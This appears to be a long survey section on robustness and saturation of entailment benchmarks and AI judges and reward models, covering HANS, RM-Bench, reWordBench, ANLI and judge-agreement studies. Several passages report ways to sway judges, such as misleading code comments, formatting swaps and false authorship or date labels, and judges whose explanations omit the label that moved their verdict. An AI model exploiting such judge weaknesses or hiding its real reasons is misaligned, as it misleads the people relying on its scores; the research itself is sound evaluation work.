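Experiments that hide the premise or the prompt measure how well a system does with only part of an item. Robustness tests give it the whole item and then change something. A robust system keeps its verdict after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo, and changes it when the correct answer is reversed. An ordinary benchmark score can't show whether a system does this, because each item usually appears in only one version.

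### Rules that usually work

If a judge was paid by an actor, then the actor paid the judge. A system can reach this conclusion by understanding the grammar, or by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment systems did the latter. They built a test set called HANS for this rule and two narrower versions of it. In each of these pairs, the rule gives the wrong answer:

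| The rule assumes entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

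McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 items in HANS from sentence templates. The rules give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did well on MultiNLI's own test items but nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. They were therefore almost perfect where the rules work, but where the rules fail they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did somewhat better than the others but failed every item whose hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

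MultiNLI could not expose this because it contains few items on which the rules fail. In its training data, 2,158 items fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of the items it covers. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.1% of the corpus. If the test items are similar, a system could get every exception wrong and score almost the same. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the premise (for example, the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care"), so a system can get them right with a second crude rule about negation.

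McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data, since other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like items to the training data made the failures less severe.

These scores are from 2019. Larger pretrained models soon did better on HANS, and the near-zero results don't describe current language models. Recent models also did well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items, which lack the best-known cues, although those items were not designed to test word overlap.

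### Edits that keep the answer and edits that reverse it

HANS consists of new sentences, but researchers can also edit existing items. In their stress tests, Naik and colleagues (2018) added empty phrases such as "and true is true" to sentences. The correct label stays the same, but the two sentences in each item share a smaller proportion of their words. The variant "and false is not true" adds a "not", which a system may have learned to associate with contradiction.

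Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a test item, typically changing the correct answer. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise about two dogs running through a field, but "There are no animals outdoors" contradicts it. A system that can recognize entailment should label both correctly.

Testing a system requires both harmless edits, which should leave its answer unchanged, and meaningful edits, which should change it. A system that gives the same answer to everything passes every stress test built only from harmless edits, while one that changes its answer after any edit can look perfectly sensitive if all the edits are meaningful. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, pointing out that a judge can be steady under harmless edits and still miss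 any number of meaningful ones. Most robustness research on judges has tested only harmless edits.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

A reward model's scores for responses about Schrödinger's cat show how style can outweigh correctness. The model gave 4.48 points to a correct response, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its score by just 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

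The example comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and programming. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. This allows nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong response is short | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response is detailed and formatted |
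|---|---|---|---|
| Right response is short | normal | hard | hard |
| Right response is detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Right response is detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Every style occurs equally often among right and wrong responses, so a judge gains nothing overall by favouring any one style.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this with simple predictors that read only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The best of these picked the right response in 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 62.4% for both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Response-only baselines like these had seemed to be missing for the latter two benchmarks, and they show that surface features can be used to predict some of the answers in both.

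Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Three of them show the range of results:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model had the best average accuracy but did worse than guessing on hard pairs, scoring 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to models of style preference.

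SOLAR has the opposite pattern. It did best when the wrong response was the more elaborate one, which suggests that it favours plain responses. A judge that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three columns, so a high hard score does not prove robustness.

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 92.8% on RM-Bench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the earlier Skywork model. If this is the usual average of the three accuracies, its hard accuracy must be at least 78.4%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. But the improvement isn't universal. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports scores from 34.2% to 90.1% on a sample of hard pairs, and its own judge, JEV, was 8.8 points less accurate on hard pairs than on normal ones.

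### Rewording, reformatting and reordering

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two responses unchanged. They tested ten of the best reward models of the time, along with GPT-4o. Some of the edits were:

- putting ten quotation marks before and after the prompt and each response
- paraphrasing all three texts
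- introducing typing errors
- renaming the variables in a program and removing unnecessary spaces
- adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the right program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one

They usually changed both responses in the same way. A response in twenty quotation marks looks worse, but so does its rival.

Models of every type and size tested lost accuracy under many of these edits, and some fell below 50%. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats of RewardBench's correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, so that the box command marked the wrong answer, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the format must have changed the model's verdict on at least a fifth of the pairs. The model still did much better than guessing, so it didn't rely on format alone.

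Of the 28 edits to RewardBench, 18 also changed which model ranked first among the seven reward models that output a score.

Some of the edits are fairer than others. A comment that calls a correct program bad is false information, and it might make a careful human reviewer hesitate too. Another edit encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Failures after typing errors or a paraphrase are more worrying because both are common in real use, although an automatic paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly. None of the edits was tailored to a particular model, and text optimised against one judge would probably do more damage.

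Programs are a good test of robustness because their correctness doesn't depend on taste. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to tasks based on programming-contest problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response, and the judges were given it in both orders. The most accurate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82% across three kinds of task and was the least sensitive to order. For some other judges, accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct response came first or second. The main scores average the two orders, so a judge that is right 80% of the time in one order and 66% in the other gets the same score as a judge that is right 73% of the time in both.

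Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *CodeJudgeBench*, added tests with changed variable names and misleading comments, and found significant instability in all the judges. But in the earlier version, deleting comments lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges by about one point, presumably because accurate comments help explain what a program is meant to do.

### Labels that influence the verdict but not the explanation

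Prompted judges can explain their verdicts, so a user might hope to spot a bad reason by reading the explanation. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge* by adding false labels to responses, for instance that a human expert had written one and an unknown source the other. They then swapped only the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

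On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. None of the explanations from either judge mentioned a label, referring instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

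The study calls these differences of 18 and 30 points "verdict shift rates", but they are net changes. If some verdicts also moved in the other direction, more than 18 or 30 of the 100 changed. Some of the other differences were only 3 to 7 points, too small to rely on with 100 pairs.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covers six judges and adds labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives its results for dates. "Shift" is the net change towards the response labelled 2025, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that refer to the date.

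| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Stories: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it on factual questions but were no less influenced by it. All six are older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

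These labels should arguably have some influence. A 1950 answer to a scientific question may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about something the judge can't check. The instructions in the 2025 study asked for the better response in terms of correctness and clarity, and did not tell the judge to ignore the labels. But a story isn't worse for being from 1950, and the judges also favoured newer stories.

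Omitting the label from the explanations is a problem even if its influence on the verdicts is sometimes reasonable. The judges had to keep their reasons brief, and a label that changes 18 verdicts in 100 need not appear in every explanation. But if it never appears, someone who checks the judge by reading its explanations will not discover the influence.

### Agreement beyond chance

These experiments mostly examine one weakness at a time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured several together for 21 prompted judges from nine providers. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

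κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Person picks B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 pairs, so p_o is 0.80. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so p_e is 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which means their agreement is 57% of the way from chance to perfect.

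A judge can also reach the same 80% agreement by always answering A. If the person picks A in 80 of 100 pairs, the judge agrees on 80 pairs, but p_e is also 0.80, so kappa is 0 and the agreement is no better than chance.

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79–85% of the comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. This gap of 33.8 to 41.3 points is the paper's main result. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78.

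Much of the rest probably comes from ties. The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is again one third, the best judge's kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included, and the 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. So the low kappas mainly show that people and judges often disagree about whether there is a winner, not that the judges are poor substitutes for a human voter.

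Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. The table gives kappa, with the rank among the 21 judges in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
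| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 (21st) | 0.37 (16th) | 0.80 (15th) |

Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, by 14 places according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to its table of ranks. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by an average of less than one point of kappa. Llama's result is more serious because it matched people's preferences about as well as the leaders did, but was right only 66% of the time on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

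### Stable judges that depend on order

Norman and colleagues also repeated the same evaluations three to five times. Two judges gave almost identical verdicts every time but were strongly biased towards a position. This is possible because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Qwen picked the response in a given position at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge, and Gemini's rate was 12.5 points away.

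High consistency was also easy to achieve in this experiment because the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero.

A judge with a low position bias can still be sensitive to order. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench items. Some verdicts moved towards the first position and others towards the second, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Anyone who relies on individual verdicts also needs to know how many change after a swap.

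Many judges are more sensitive to the order of the answers on harder items. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after a swap on 8% of MT-Bench items and 25% of JudgeBench items. But the rate fell for the two strongest judges, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so these models might do better in normal use. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better than other models at judging programs.

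### Changes that judges miss

A judge can ignore order, formatting and length and still overlook a change of meaning. Chen and colleagues tested this with scientific claims. "The method may improve performance in this basin" becomes a broader claim if it refers to all basins, and a stronger one if "may improve" becomes "substantially and consistently improves". Three people checked whether each edit took the claim beyond the evidence. After this check, there were 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones, such as changes to formatting or the order of clauses.

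The seven judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They changed their verdicts more often when an edit made a claim broader (38%) than when it made one stronger (26%). When an edit removed a cautious word such as "may", they changed their verdicts 21% of the time. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of all meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, did so on 9%.

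The procedure accounts for part of this insensitivity. Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores, then chose a cut-off for each judge at which it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. A cut-off that strict also hides some reactions to edits that matter. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and the edits covered one kind of error, so the figures may not apply to stronger judges or other tasks. But they show that a judge can pass the usual robustness tests and still miss most of the changes that matter.

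The study also shows how hard it is to decide which edits are harmless. Chen and colleagues planned to include longer versions of each sentence, but the first ones contained phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. After they removed such phrases, one annotator still thought many of the added descriptions changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. They dropped the longer versions from the results. Similar doubts apply to any test that counts a judge's reaction to a reworded text as a mistake.

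### Less length bias, and some repairs

The early worry that judges favour long answers now seems less serious. Norman and colleagues measured how each judge's verdicts on MT-Bench correlated with the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers warn that this result comes from one measure and one set of instructions.

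The correlations with length are also surprisingly low. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench with predictors that used only surface features, and they suspect that people there partly prefer longer answers. If so, the verdicts of judges that usually agree with people should also correlate somewhat with length. The low correlations are good evidence against a strong length bias on this benchmark, but they don't give a precise estimate of the bias.

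Some reward models are now biased against long responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, a correct one of similar length and a much longer correct one. An older model favoured the long solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised long solutions and sometimes chose a short wrong one over a long right one. According to Chen and colleagues, always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs, so the benchmark wouldn't discourage this bias.

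All five models were also less accurate when the correct answer expressed doubt. When it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. They average the lists for long correct answers and for short ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the lists change when answers get longer. The correction removes that part of every list:

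h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with h = (3, 2) and p = (1, 0). Then p · h is 3, and the corrected list is (0, 2). The first number, which encoded the length, is now 0, and the second is unchanged.

This reduced the biases related to length, doubt and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly on sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user) and on preferences for particular language models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues think these two biases are too entangled with other features to remove along a single direction.

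Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. They paraphrased each response in the training data and penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. If s is the target score, the penalty for one response is

(score of original − s)² + α × (score of original − score of paraphrase)²

where α sets the weight of the second part. Suppose the target is 0.8 and the model gives the original 0.8 but the paraphrase 0.5. Ordinary training finds nothing wrong, while the new penalty with α = 1 is 0.09. A model can't escape by giving every text the same score, because the first part would then penalise it.

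The retrained model was also more robust to kinds of edits it had not seen in training, which suggests that it learned more than how to handle paraphrases. On the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, the edits lowered its accuracy roughly half as much as they lowered that of a model trained in the standard way.

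## Reaching the ceiling and moving to a harder test

A benchmark can no longer help anyone choose between the best systems once they all get nearly the same score. Researchers call this saturation, and they usually respond by building a harder test. Entailment researchers did so twice in 2019 alone, and builders of judge benchmarks have been doing it since 2024.

### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models that all score about 40% on a hard test may share a weakness that the next generation won't have, and the scores may then spread out again.

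Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, R is that gap divided by SE, and S is the saturation index. S is 1 if the two models tie, and it falls towards 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if S is at least 0.7.

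The remaining term, n_eff, is the effective number of test items. It would normally be the actual number, n, but the study uses the square root of n. Take an invented benchmark with 3,000 items, on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%:

| Sample size used | n_eff | SE | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | about 55 | 4.5 points | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Full n | 3,000 | 0.6 points | 3.26 | 0.00002 |

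The first row describes a saturated benchmark, and the second one that easily separates its top models. A gap of 2 points is about one item on a 55-item test, which could be luck, but it is 60 items on a 3,000-item test, which luck rarely produces.

Akhtar and colleagues reduce the sample size for a practical reason. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. Statistically, the full n gives the right sampling error if the items are independent, and even that usually overstates the noise in a comparison of two models that answer the same items. But leaderboard scores also vary with the wording of the instructions and other settings, and adding items doesn't remove this variation. Taking the square root may roughly allow for it, but there is no reason to expect the allowance to match the actual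 amount.

Switching to the full n left only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) in the same one of five saturation levels. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks with each other, but whether a particular benchmark counts as saturated depends heavily on a convention about which n to use.

S also doesn't measure the second half of the definition. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a high S could mean either saturation or stagnation. If the top models in the invented example had scored 41% and 39%, S would be 0.96, higher than with the original scores, because scores near 50% are noisier than scores near 100%.

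By the default measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated. The study's main findings about the causes are weaker than its abstract suggests:

- **Age.** The saturated share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model with many factors. The other was the number of items, which the formula for S partly guarantees.
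- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts curated were less saturated than others of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so age may explain part of the difference.
- **Public test sets.** Keeping the test items private made no visible difference. Only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.

If every strong model reaches the ceiling on a good test of some ability, the models may simply have mastered that ability. But on entailment benchmarks, the best systems reached the ceiling while other tests still exposed obvious mistakes.

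### Entailment systems overtake the human baseline

In 2018 researchers combined several entailment datasets with other tasks in the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). Four of its nine tasks were forms of entailment, including MultiNLI and a merger of several RTE sets. A public leaderboard ranked systems by their average score. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks. The table gives the scores over time.

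| Date | Benchmark | Best score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SNLI | 86.5% | about 93% |
| October 2019 | SNLI | 92.9% | about 93% |
| 2018, at launch | GLUE | 70.0 | not yet measured |
| 24 May 2019 | GLUE | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 2019, at launch | SuperGLUE | nearly 20 points below people | majority vote of crowdworkers |
| April 2021 | SuperGLUE | all eight tasks "effectively saturated" | as above |

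The SNLI baseline is only a rough basis for comparison. It measures how often the writer's intended label matched the majority label, among validated pairs that had one. The 2018 score is the highest among the three systems Gururangan and colleagues tested, so another system may have done better that year.

Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured GLUE's human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, who first practised on 20 examples of a task. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue, which was easy because they could look at the answers and change their own. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

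A majority vote of five is usually more accurate than one person's answer, which gives people an advantage in this baseline. But the systems had far more training. On the task of judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, BERT learned from 364,000 labelled examples, while the workers saw 20. BERT scored 89.3% and the workers 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the labels on this task, and they suspect that BERT had learned the dataset's conventions from the training examples. When they trained BERT on only 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

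The systems' lead over people in July 2019 may also have depended on one small task. GLUE included an entailment version of the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, with only 147 test items. In May the leading system scored 65.1% on it, no better than always giving the most common answer. Within months, other researchers raised the best score to 90.4% by generating extra training data with a simple rule. That 25-point gain raises a nine-task average by 2.8 points. If the July leader benefited from this method, it would have scored about 85.6 without it, below the human baseline.

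A point gained by a trick on one small task raised GLUE's average as much as a point gained by better understanding of the 393,000-example MultiNLI corpus, which gave researchers an incentive to look for such tricks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *SuperGLUE* that the average had become unsuitable for measuring progress. They also reported that systems still did badly on a set of expert-written entailment items that came with GLUE but didn't count towards the average. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, the best system scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80.

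For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues invited other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tested BERT and a group of people on the suitable ones, then dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. Two of the eight chosen tasks tested entailment: RTE, on which the best system still trailed people by about 7 points, and CommitmentBank, in which the system judges whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause.

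This procedure guaranteed a gap between BERT and people in 2019, but *On General Language Understanding* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the best system was comfortably above the human baseline. The paper gives two possible explanations: machines had achieved general language understanding, or the benchmark had failed to capture what that involves. It describes the second as the consensus.

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, describes a general cycle in which one group publishes a dataset and argues that it is challenging, other groups soon improve on the first results, and research moves on to the next dataset. Schlangen complains that researchers rarely explain why this is progress, or towards what. SuperGLUE fits this description well, because its builders chose tasks largely for their difficulty, and tasks that were difficult for BERT can stop being difficult as models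 improve.

### Writing items to defeat the current model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, tried to make the harder test part of the method. Their dataset, ANLI, came from three rounds of the following procedure:

1. A crowdworker sees a short passage and a label, such as "entailment", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. A model predicts the label, and the worker sees its probabilities. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in the later ones.
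3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people check the label. A third person decides if they disagree.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new items, and the next round begins.

In one passage from the third round, a goose runs onto a rugby field and leaves while the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

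The training data include items that the model got right, but the test sets contain only its confirmed mistakes. Fooling the model became harder as it improved. Workers' attempts produced a confirmed mistake 18.3% of the time in the first round and 8.1% in the second, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The rate rose slightly to 8.6% in the third round because the researchers added new kinds of text, including news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

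The best system at launch scored 55.1% across ANLI's three rounds, compared with 33% for guessing, while systems of the same kind scored above 90% on SNLI. ANLI also avoided two known weaknesses of SNLI. Hypothesis-only baselines did poorly on it, and some of the test items came from workers who had written none of the training data.

### The case against selecting failures

ANLI's method has a cost, which Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out alongside four criteria for a good benchmark:

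- **Validity.** A system that scores clearly higher should really be better at the task. The items must cover the full range of relevant language, without artifacts that allow a high score by other means.
- **Reliable annotation.** The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should handle items on which careful people disagree.
- **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
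- **Social bias.** A system with harmful biases should not have an advantage over an otherwise equal system without them.

They argue that selecting items that a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these criteria. It removes whatever the model already does well, so the test no longer covers the whole task. It also favours systems that differ from the adversary (the model the writers tried to fool) over systems that are better. A new system can do well by making fewer mistakes than the adversary or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out the items that would expose those different mistakes.

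ANLI's own results show this effect. The table compares BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger successor. Both trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI.

| System | MultiNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero because the test contains only items that this model got wrong. RoBERTa does better than BERT on MultiNLI and beats it by nearly 48 points in the first round, but scores lower than BERT in the other two. The ranking depends on which system the writers were trying to fool. Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3 so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of just one, but the writers still seem to have found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share.

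Selecting failures can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose a model is really wrong on 8% of the items people write, and another 1% have a wrong label that the checkers accept. If the model answers those mislabelled items correctly, they count as failures. A test made only of failures then has wrong labels on about 11% of its items, compared with 1% before selection.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix ordinary benchmarks, with better writing methods, more checking and larger test sets. Test sets need to be larger when scores are near 100%. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does one from 98% to 98.1%, but they estimate that detecting the second takes a hundred times as many items. Simple sampling theory gives a factor of about 12, because scores near 100% are less noisy, but a test with 3,000 items would still need more than 36,000.

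They also explain how a system can appear superhuman on items with no clear answer. In one of their examples, people disagree about whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. A person taking the test answers from their own reading, while a system trained on thousands of labels can predict the most popular answer. The system can therefore match the answer key more often than any individual without understanding the sentences better.

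### Entailment tests after the leaderboards

Entailment tests dropped out of the evaluation of new language models even though they could still separate models to some extent. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues gave five of these tests to six models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The models had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few solved examples. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on nearly every test. The best scores were 80–90% on some tests, but no model exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI, where the best score at launch was 48.3%.

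This is consistent with the claim that most of these tests are saturated. The Llama models in the comparison had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and a test can separate models of such different sizes without separating the five best. Madaan and colleagues mainly argue that entailment tests remain useful to developers, for instance for following a large model's progress during training. Even that use has limits, because an 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS over its first 2 trillion tokens of training.

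They also checked whether contamination had inflated the scores. For each test item, they measured how much of its text appeared in the training data in stretches of at least eight tokens. They then compared accuracy on the full test with accuracy on the items that had little overlap. If models benefit from having seen the other items, removing those should lower the score, but it made almost no difference, apart from an erratic result on ANLI when very few items were left. Much of the overlap probably comes from the premises, which the benchmark builders took from public texts, so a model may have seen a premise without seeing the hypothesis or the label.

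ANLI has lasted much longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE. In 2026, seven years after the first results, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 78% accuracy for Grok 4.7 on 400 ANLI items. The remaining 22% may not all be mistakes by the model. On one of ANLI's published sample items, about whether melee weapons are good for ranged combat, one of the three checkers disagreed with the label.

### Judge scores since 2024

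Judge benchmarks have gone through similar changes in less time. The scores in this table come from different groups using different scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Benchmark | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | JudgeBench | GPT-4o, short instructions | 50.9% |
| 2024 | JudgeBench | GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 56.6% |
| 2024 | JudgeBench | o1-preview | 75.4% |
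| 2025 | JudgeBench | o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |
| 2026 | JudgeBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 94% |
| 2025 | RewardBench, Reasoning section | Best model | up to 97% |
| 2026 | RewardBench, 1,000 pairs | Best of nine prompted judges | 95.5% |
| 2025 | RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% |

The 94% is an estimate based on the chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 that Norman and colleagues measured. With two equally common answers, the accuracy is (1 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.94.

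Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's performance with short instructions as no better than guessing. This is slightly unfair, because a judge that guessed separately for each order of a pair would score only 25% under JudgeBench's rules. But GPT-4o was clearly a poor judge of these pairs, which it had written itself.

JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it shares ANLI's weakness. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Changing the adversary reversed the ranking, as it had with BERT and RoBERTa. Claude beat GPT-4o by 64.3% to 56.6% on the pairs GPT-4o wrote, but lost by 44.8% to 53.9% on the pairs it wrote itself.

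The later gains on JudgeBench probably reflect better reasoning. o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model was the same each time, so differences in training data can't explain the gain. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions themselves. The models' overall accuracy as solvers was within 7 points of their accuracy as judges, and within 2 points for three of the four. A judge benchmark built from exam questions may therefore saturate simply because models learn to answer the exam questions.

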